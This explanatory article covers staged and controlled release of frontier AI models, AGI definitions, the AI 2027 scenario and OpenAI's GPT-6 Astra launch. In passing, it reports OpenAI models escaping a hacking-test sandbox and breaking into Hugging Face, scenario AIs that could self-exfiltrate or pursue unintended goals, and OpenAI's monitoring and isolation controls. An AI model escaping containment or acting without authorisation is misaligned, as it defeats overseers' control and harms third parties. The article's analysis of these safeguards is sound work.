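# The staged release of a first AGI-level AI model: access, cost, scale and use in the first months

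## What is a staged release, and who decides that a model is AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Definitions differ, and so do judgements about when a system meets one. A company that believes it has trained such a model must decide who may use it, in what form, and how soon, whether or not others agree that it is AGI. The company can keep the model for its own work (internal deployment), sell access to a few chosen customers or to anyone who pays, or publish the model outright. In a staged release, the company gives access to successive groups of users, or releases successively stronger versions, with time to learn between steps.

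On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened a model named GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that other paying customers were to get access within days, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Whether Astra is AGI is disputed. How much OpenAI could still control after the release depends on where the model is physically located.

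### What a developer can take back

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during an expensive process called training. Running the finished model is called inference. Chips combine the input text with the weights to produce new text one token at a time. A token is somewhat shorter than a word, and developers measure and price usage in tokens. With enough chips, many instances, or copies, of the model can run from the same weights at once.

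Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer, so access depends largely on whether the weights leave the developer's machines. OpenAI keeps Astra's weights on servers, and customers send requests over the internet, either through a product such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call on the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download.

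Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, slow down or cut off a user, repair the safeguards, and withdraw the model altogether. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses these powers over that copy. Safety testing also loses much of its value, because other people run altered versions that the testers never examined. Researchers have stripped the safety training from downloaded models for a few hundred dollars' worth of computing. Toh and Jain grant that open weights have benefits, including private use, independent auditing and less dependence on a few suppliers. They would keep open weights for weaker models but object to them for the strongest systems. A company that hosts a model first can still publish the weights later, but it cannot take them back after that.

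Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, had set out the underlying reasoning when the debate was still mostly about which research results to publish. A model's weights are both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which does useful work on the right computer. Choosing how much information to share is a poor way to control the tool, because no amount lets recipients do only good things with it. Shevlane's example is the chatbot DialoGPT. Its makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. Developers also cannot recall information that turns out to be dangerous or stop recipients from passing it on.

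A developer can avoid much of this by keeping control of the model and letting others use it. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. It depends partly on use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. A developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or vet its customers and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis. But use controls do little if a user can alter the model or rebuild it without them, so the developer has to prevent that too. Shevlane therefore prefers to keep the model on servers, where users cannot modify it because they have no local copy.

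Controlled access is a plainer term for the same idea. People can use the model only through the developer's servers, on conditions that depend on who they are and what they do. In a trusted-access programme, vetted users also get capabilities that the developer withholds from others.

Controlled access leaves considerable power with whoever owns the servers. Shevlane replies that a regulator or another outside body could set the terms instead of the owner. Toh and Jain propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, sort models into tiers and decide who may use each tier.

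### From GPT-2 to models behind a server

OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published the weights in four sizes over nine months. *Staged release*, a post on the forum reader GreaterWrong, quotes the schedule from OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019): 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and all 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI explained in the report that it had feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. By November it had found minimal evidence of misuse and had learned from the model's beneficial uses and from outside partners who studied it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the staged release as a way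 to allow time for testing and for society to get used to such models.

OpenAI could have stopped at any step, but it could not have withdrawn weights it had already published. The plan also depended on keeping the larger versions secure until their release. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, offering hosted access before it released the weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023).

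The term broadened when developers began to offer their best models only through servers. In the *Staged release* post, it can mean offering a weaker version first, limiting the number of users at first, or temporarily disabling some functions, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data). The post was rather sceptical of the practice. It argued that new models seldom improved much on old ones, so there was little change to smooth, and that a developer that tested thoroughly and watched closely for misuse would hardly need stages. But it doubted that any company was doing those things very well, and expected stages to matter more once a smallish gain in ability could enable catastrophic misuse.

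*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes letting a neutral third party choose the early users. Otherwise, outside auditors might seem to risk losing their early access if they published something unflattering.

Solaiman places staged release on a gradient of six levels, from the most closed to the most open:

| Level | What people outside the developer get |
|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, and perhaps no knowledge that the model exists |
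| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a planned period |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface |
| Cloud or API | Use from their own software, under tracking and limits |
| Downloadable | The weights, though perhaps not the training data |
| Fully open | Every component, with documentation |

Further down the table, outsiders can study and audit more, and the developer has less control. Staged release differs from the other entries because it describes a change in access over time rather than a fixed level of access. GPT-2's staged release ended with the model available to download, while Astra's extended access from a few organisations to a larger paying public without releasing the weights. So even a broad release, the point at which ordinary paying customers and software developers can use a model, may be far from fully open. Solaiman also treats the decision to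 restrict access to approved people as separate from the choice of interface, and warns that approved users may share their access.

### Several tests for one word

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, because the system has to work on its own and do better than people at most paid work, which taken literally includes physical work such as plumbing. Paraphrases of the definition vary a good deal. Fortune (2025) gave it as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better, while Fortune (2026) gave it as *all* economically valuable work.

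*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold for AGI with a scale. It grades systems by how well they perform and, separately, by how wide a range of tasks they cover. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and the grades above it are expert, virtuoso and superhuman. The paper rated the chatbots of the time "emerging", one grade below competent. Musser makes the same distinction in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were already general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, sets the threshold for AGI much lower than DeepMind's "competent" grade. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. By that standard, AGI arrived years ago.

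OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to a financial test for AGI in 2023. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors could claim, according to a report by The Information recounted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). A profit threshold is workable in a contract but is a poor measure of intelligence, since a narrow but lucrative product could meet it and a general model in a price war could fail.

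The contract needed a test for AGI because Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. In 2019 OpenAI had agreed to license its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. VentureBeat described a later arrangement in which the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and the resulting system would then fall outside Microsoft's licence. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early. In October 2025 the two companies changed the procedure, and OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, while Microsoft's licence for models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

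Six months later, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) ended the link, announcing that the payments would continue through 2030, under a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The post does not mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in force. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* likewise reports that the companies scrapped the terms in April.

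Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* emphasizes the 129 days between that announcement and the Astra briefing. The interval is not evidence of a motive, but the amendment does affect how much weight a declaration deserves. Before April, a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments, so Microsoft had a strong reason to contest a weak one, and a panel was to hear the dispute. By September, OpenAI could make the claim at no cost under the contract, and Microsoft no longer had that reason to contest it.

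### The argument over Astra

Brockman's claim was softer than the headlines. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people looking back might date its arrival to about this model. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, gave his own opinion as "I do think we're there." Earlier in the year, he had put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way there, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. The company has not announced AGI, and NDTV noted that its official documents on Astra contain no formal declaration.

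His chief executive, Sam Altman, was less enthusiastic. Days before the launch, Altman told the Sources podcast that AGI was at best very poorly defined and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" within days of the launch. His message, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, also mentioned the Nvidia hardware behind Astra and another 400,000 chips about to come online. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* pointed out that Huang sells those chips. He had already announced AGI's arrival once that year, based on a modest definition of AGI as an AI agent that builds a briefly popular app worth a billion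 dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

Researchers without a product to launch did not agree either. Ben Goertzel, who was working on AGI long before companies took up the term, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and would learn better than people do from much less reading. Higher test scores would not address either objection.

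OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. But Astra got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, where TechSpot reported that it trailed several of Anthropic's Claude models. If Astra is AGI because of its benchmark scores, it is hard to see why its closest rivals are not. OpenAI's omission of a result from GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, is more awkward for the charter definition. Tech Trenches could not find one in the launch announcement or in the system card, the technical report on the model's abilities and risks. A high score would not have settled much, since GDPval sets single tasks and a job goes on for months, but the test is the closest OpenAI has to a measure of what its charter describes.

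Nobody has the authority to rule that a model is AGI. This made little practical difference to Astra's release, because OpenAI had tied its precautions to capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance in a company's safety policy, that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release for extra safety testing after it determined that Astra's hacking ability could reach the "critical" level, and that it then limited the strongest of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

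Whatever people call such a model, its effects in the first months depend on four processes: access, running capacity, cost and integration. The developer controls access by admitting more users or holding them back. Running capacity is how many copies of the model the available chips can support, and how many human-equivalent workers those copies amount to. One human-equivalent worker is the output that matches one person's working day on tasks the model can do. Cost falls as engineers make inference more efficient and as developers use distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model to imitate the stronger one. Integration into products and workplaces can take longer, because a company may have permission to use the model and the money to pay for it long before it has reorganised any work around it.

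## What do the written scenarios say will happen?

Well before the Astra launch, forecasters had described how a company might release an AGI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) was the most detailed attempt. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month from its first clumsy AI agents to systems that surpass people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them livelier.

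The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI is speeding up AI research, and the team thought events in that year could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than written.

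### How OpenBrain releases its models

OpenBrain starts out three to nine months ahead of its rivals and prioritizes models that can help with its own research. In late 2025 it trains Agent-1 and uses it internally. Early in 2026 several public models, one of them open-weight, catch up with the older Agent-0, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. Late that year, when rivals seem to be catching up again, OpenBrain sells Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier to adapt to particular jobs.

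In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2. The model triples the speed of OpenBrain's research on algorithms, and the safety team finds that it might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there if it escaped. *AI 2027* puts the word "responsibly" in scare quotes when describing the decision and adds that the company wants the model for research anyway. A footnote gives more ordinary reasons. Further training is still improving Agent-2 a good deal, so there is no particular reason to make it a product yet, and a few months often pass between a company's internal results and a release. About 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 government officials know what the model can do, as do a number of Chinese spies. China steals the weights in February.

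Agent-3 follows in March. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which the team rates as equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working 30 times faster than a person. This conversion is loose, since it implies four copies per programmer, while a footnote gives roughly eight per automated coder. The added labour makes algorithms research only four times faster, because extra programming brings diminishing returns and other bottlenecks remain. OpenBrain plans to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future, so its safety team worries less about misuse by outsiders and more about whether the model has developed unintended goals.

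By May neither model is on sale, which gives people some time before they lose jobs to the models. Britain's AI safety institute has not seen them either, because OpenBrain's promise to share models with the institute before deployment covered only external deployment.

In June, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computing power and spends another 25% on experiments. Research on algorithms now goes ten times faster than it would without AI, so a month's work yields about a year's progress. Overall AI progress speeds up less, because computing power is still growing at its usual rate. The team assumes that better algorithms and more computing power each account for about half of normal progress. The average of ten times the normal speed and normal speed is 5.5, which the team rounds to "about 5x".

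In July, other American companies release models nearly as good as the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI and puts Agent-3-mini on sale. Agent-3-mini is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper, and it is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee. Outside evaluators get it one week before the public does. One of them retrains it on published biological data and finds that the retrained model could give amateurs dangerous help with a weapon, but the release goes ahead. The model's safeguards hold up well against users who try to get round them, so the danger is small as long as the weights stay on OpenBrain's servers.

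Investors pour billions into start-ups that build on the model, companies almost stop hiring new programmers, and consultants who help businesses adopt AI are busier than ever. Among Americans, 25% approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove.

Nobody outside OpenBrain and the American government has used the full Agent-3 at this point. In August the White House gives the other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, limited access to some isolated copies. By September OpenBrain is using a stronger model, Agent-4, for its own work, and a leaked memo reveals it to the public in October. The allies are furious to learn that they have been shown obsolete models. The story then has two endings. In the one the team thought more likely, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in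 control.

### Why the company sells the weaker model

Several claims about cause and effect sit inside this plot, and they are easier to argue with than the dates.

The first concerns chips, which cannot serve customers and run experiments at the same time. OpenBrain expects to gain far more from faster research than from sales, so its researchers get priority over customers in using the best model. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that OpenBrain distils Agent-3-mini from Agent-3 so that serving the public will "not bottleneck the internal workloads". If Agent-3-mini, which is ten times cheaper, needs a tenth of the computing, the 6% that runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 could run 2.5 million copies of the mini version.

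The shortage of chips explains why the mass market gets the small model, but it can't be the only reason no outside customer gets the large one at any price. By the same figures, 2,500 copies of Agent-3 would take up 0.06% of OpenBrain's computing power, and some bank or drug company would surely pay a great deal for them. Secrecy and the model's dangers must also be reasons, and they would still apply if chips were plentiful.

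In *AI 2027*, competition determines when OpenBrain releases models to the public. Agent-1, Agent-1-mini and Agent-3-mini all come out as rivals catch up or close in. Between January and July 2027 no rival is close, and OpenBrain releases nothing. The size of its lead therefore determines how long it can wait. This is probably the weakest part of the scenario, because the real lead has turned out smaller. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team's review of its own scenario, put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months, compared with three to nine in the scenario. If release follows competition, a gap that small suggests much shorter waits. But a narrow lead could also lengthen them, since it may make a company even less willing to give up research chips to customers.

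The public gets a reduced version of OpenBrain's best model about four months late. AI roughly doubles the company's overall rate of progress in March and multiplies it by about five by June, so the delay amounts to between 8 and 20 months of progress at today's usual pace. Customers also go straight from Agent-1-mini to Agent-3-mini without ever using Agent-2, which gives them little chance to adjust step by step.

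### OpenAI's gradual path

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) had described a very different approach to the decision OpenBrain faces two years earlier. It is a statement of intentions, with no dates or quantities. The company wanted to deploy each more powerful system as it was developed and learn from running it in the real world. It said a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low.

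OpenAI argued mainly that because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, a company that planned without real-world feedback would probably plan for the wrong things. It would do better to release something, watch what happened and correct course. Deploying less powerful versions first would also reduce the number of situations in which society has "one shot to get it right". OpenAI thought that wider use would mostly do good, and mentioned its API and open-sourcing as ways to promote it. It also said that efforts like its own should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that there should be public standards for when to stop a training run, release a model or pull one from use.

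| | *AI 2027* | OpenAI's plan of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from internal use to release | About four months for Agent-3, and then only as a smaller version; Agent-2 is still unreleased after four months | No figure, but each stronger system follows the last into use |
| Who goes first | OpenBrain's own researchers and some American officials, then evaluators for a week, then the public | Independent auditors, then the public |
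| What triggers release | Rivals come close to matching the company | The company has built a stronger system and wants to learn from its use |
| What the company holds back | Agent-2, the full Agent-3 and Agent-4 | Nothing by default, though the plan can change if the risks grow |

The last entry in the table matters most. OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, for instance if releases empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. It said it would significantly change its plans if that happened. OpenBrain could cite that statement when it withholds Agent-2.

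The two documents also agree that the difficulty lies with AI that can speed up its own development. OpenAI treated AI that can accelerate science as a special case, since an AGI that sped up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly. It thought the leading developers might then need to coordinate to slow down. It gave no rule for who should have access to such a model in the meantime, and most of OpenBrain's story takes place in that situation. The gradual path depends on the public using something close to the best model. If the company keeps its best model for internal work, people adapt to a version that the developer has already surpassed, and their feedback comes too late to help with the next one.

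OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* still describes safety as a science that learns from iterative deployment, on the grounds that nobody can predict every problem from theory. But in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and wrote that the company would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary. Scaling means building more powerful models, so this promise is about training and leaves open how long a finished model should wait before release. It is still much more guarded than the 2023 plan, which was by default to build and deploy the next system.

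### Slower stories

Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a story with no such burst. The big companies keep releasing better reasoning models through 2025 and into 2026, and customers have little trouble getting access. But to get much out of the models, they must first customise them, review their security and train their staff. The promised transformation arrives gradually, and private investors lose patience and stop funding huge new training facilities. OpenBrain's customers barely seem to face these delays in adopting AI.

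L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, which appeared two months before the OpenBrain story, covers 15 years. According to a summary from Alexander's blog, reproduced in the wiki entry *L Rudolf L*, the takeoff is extremely slow, and the story assumes that researchers will solve the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. The story likens the years from 2027 to 2030 to a frog's experience in slowly heating water, and white-collar work ends only in the 2030s. On that view no single release is the turning point, so it would be hard to name the month in which AGI reached the public.

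*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is slower than the OpenBrain story and, unlike it, is a recommendation. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every mental task, would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. The two governments set the pace of events, whereas rivalry between companies and countries sets it in the OpenBrain story.

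### How much weight a scenario can bear

*AI 2027* is so specific that most of its details are almost certain to be wrong, and its team knew this. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said the story was meant to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. Detail makes a forecast less likely to come true, but it gives critics something definite to reject. On large questions, such as the timing and the government's involvement, the team tried to write what it thought most likely. It then added particulars that it considered improbable. Lifland put the chance that AIs would develop the specific goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%.

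Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have worked either. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a story without any such event is less likely than not. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises.

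The team kept the story's dates even though Kokotajlo's own estimate had already moved later, because delaying the whole plot by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting. It could adjust its computing figures late in the process without much trouble.

The team tried for a while to write a good ending in which the world slows down long enough to make AI safe with a comfortable margin, but it could not find a version that seemed realistic. In the hopeful ending it published, the company has only a few months to spare and gets lucky. The failed attempt is weak evidence that such a slowdown is hard to achieve, since the team may just have run out of ideas.

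On release, the scenario is most useful for the conditions it sets out. A company has good reason to keep its best model to itself if research gains a lot from the model, chips are scarce and no rival is close. The conclusion depends on these conditions, which may not hold in a real case. The one week for evaluators is a telling detail, but the story gives no argument for a week over a month, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a forecast.

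Critics have mostly attacked the larger plot. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the whole thing a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which cites a Guardian report. It is fiction, but it can still get a company's incentives right. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, had a more useful objection. He said that AI would need far more practical skill in messy real situations for such a scenario to come about, and that the world's enormous inertia would delay complete social change. His objection applies to what customers do with Agent-3-mini after July, but less to the months before, when only OpenBrain has to change its habits.

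### What has happened to the dates

The title of *AI 2027* caused a lot of confusion. At publication, the team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but the most likely year can still have a low probability. The median, the date by which a forecaster gives AGI an even chance of having arrived, was later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the story began and 2028 when it came out, and Lifland's was already 2031. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four futures in five would go more slowly.

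Both forecasters then moved their AGI forecasts later, Kokotajlo by more than two years and Lifland by about four. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Several newspapers reported this as an expert postponing the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that the newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the year previously given as most likely with a new median, and that nobody on the team had ever been confident about 2027.

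Early in 2026 the team marked its predictions for 2025, the first stretch of the story. It asked how fast reality was moving compared with the plot, and the AI Futures Project settled on about 65% of the predicted speed for the things it could count. The results were uneven:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | Best score 74.5% |
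| Annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October |
| Rivals three to nine months behind | Zero to two months |

Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, but AI's contribution to research was behind, mainly because the team decided it had overestimated the starting point. One of the graders makes the same point in a comment on Second Thoughts, and adds that revenue is now even further ahead of the prediction.

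The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. The team chose this method because 7 of its 15 individual predictions were about computing power and it did not want those to dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The team scored its own predictions, but it published them with the scores in a spreadsheet that anyone can check. Alexander, who helped write the story, was more generous in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he credited it with foreseeing the quick rise of coding agents in early 2026. None of these assessments cover the release of an AGI, because the company in the story does not begin to withhold its best model until January 2027.

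During 2026 the forecasts reversed direction and moved earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone, which comes before AGI, is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the estimates slightly earlier again.

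The large shift came on 10 November, just after METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. On this measure, reality was five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given such a speed-up by November a chance of under 4%.

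All members of the team now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AGI, which they define as AI better than top experts at virtually every task, will exist before 2028. The team has moved its dates by years in both directions within 20 months, which shows how uncertain such dates are. The new dates rely heavily on one report about one company. The team posted them in a hurry, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and assumed that nobody deliberately slows down.

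## What happened when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra?

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from internal tests that the unreleased Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It made this concern public the next day, unlike OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, which keeps quiet about what Agent-2 can do. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy, first published in December 2023, that contains its capability thresholds. OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models above "High" for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its best model on sale that summer.

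### What the Critical level requires

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn flaws of every severity into working attacks, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

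A model at the Critical level can still be released, but some of the required safeguards apply long before any customer is involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that people might use the model to attack others, or that the model might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. The second danger exists as soon as the model runs inside the company with access to tools and networks, so a finding about hacking slowed training and testing at OpenAI as well as the launch.

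OpenAI began taking precautions when it suspected that Astra met the threshold, and took another 25 days to decide that it did. On 7 August it paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow down development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

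OpenAI's staff were using Astra at least four weeks before the public could. The monitoring rule of 7 August covered all use of the model with tools, which OpenAI said included use beyond training and evaluation. Astra had also helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems before its launch. It is unclear how much earlier internal use began.

### What OpenAI paused in August

Some of the stoppages stemmed from an earlier incident. In July, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI learned of the breach only after Hugging Face made it public.

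On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that, immediately after the break-in, it had stopped running its strongest models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then cleared the rest of the work case by case. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. At the time of the disclosure, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

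OpenAI gave no dates for the two-week pause. If it was over by 18 August, as the wording suggests, it began at least three days before the warning about Astra, so the warning can't have prompted it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the pause to the framework, which it said committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure. The later explanation fits the dates better. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

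The new internal rules delayed research and required extra computing. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any work that ran code written by a model, and it separated risky work from the internet so that a single failure would not give a model access. Automated monitors checked what the models did and what they wrote while reasoning. If a monitor reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored, and wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first.

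Rivals did not follow OpenAI's pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one. Both companies were slowing some releases and offering models to selected partners first, "but neither is stopping," according to Axios.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. The large runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so the hold is very unlikely to have delayed the version released six days later, though it may well have delayed the next one. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

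On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. Expert testers had seen it find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. In the same post, the company judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. OpenAI made both judgements itself, under a policy it had written.

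### The launch and the apology

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, on Thursday 3 September. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised access that day to "a limited set of organizations". All ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users were to get access "over the coming days", along with developers who used the API or the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento “caótico” de GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the first organisations were business customers that already had access to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity platform. A few companies had tried the model before the launch. The announcement quotes Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, on its early testing, and the trading firm Jane Street on the results of its programming tests.

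ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who then paid $100 or $200 a month, were used to getting new models on the first day, but this time OpenAI announced the model without giving them access. They filled the replies to OpenAI employees' launch posts with complaints. When Altman wrote that wider access would come soon, one user asked whether that meant next week, tomorrow or the weekend.

That evening Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, offered to compensate paying users with one "banked reset" for each day they went without Astra. Customers can save a banked reset and use it later to restore a used-up allowance. News reports disagree about whether the count began on 3 or 4 September, probably because Thursday evening in California was already Friday in Asia.

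In a message reproduced in Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*, Altman shared the offer and apologised for "the messy rollout". He promised that Pro subscribers would come first, as usual, and said he hoped people could use Astra at the weekend but couldn't guarantee it. One customer replied, "This relationship is unhealthy as hell", while others were delighted with the resets and said they would happily wait another week or two.

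### When each group got access

Access came sooner than Altman had been willing to promise. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reported in *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026) that he had opened Astra to all Plus, Pro, Enterprise, Business and Business Premium users. The report appeared at 09:04 on 5 September in Beijing, just after 6 p.m. on 4 September in California, so all of these groups were officially included about a day after the launch. Pro, Enterprise and Business Premium customers seem to have got access first, since both IT Home and The Free Press Journal describe Plus and Business as the latest additions.

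Not every account on a plan that included GPT-6 Astra got the model when OpenAI announced it. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* warned that OpenAI was turning on access gradually and had given no date for any account. On 7 September, Jordan News' *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus* (2026) described a rollout that was still reaching more Plus accounts.

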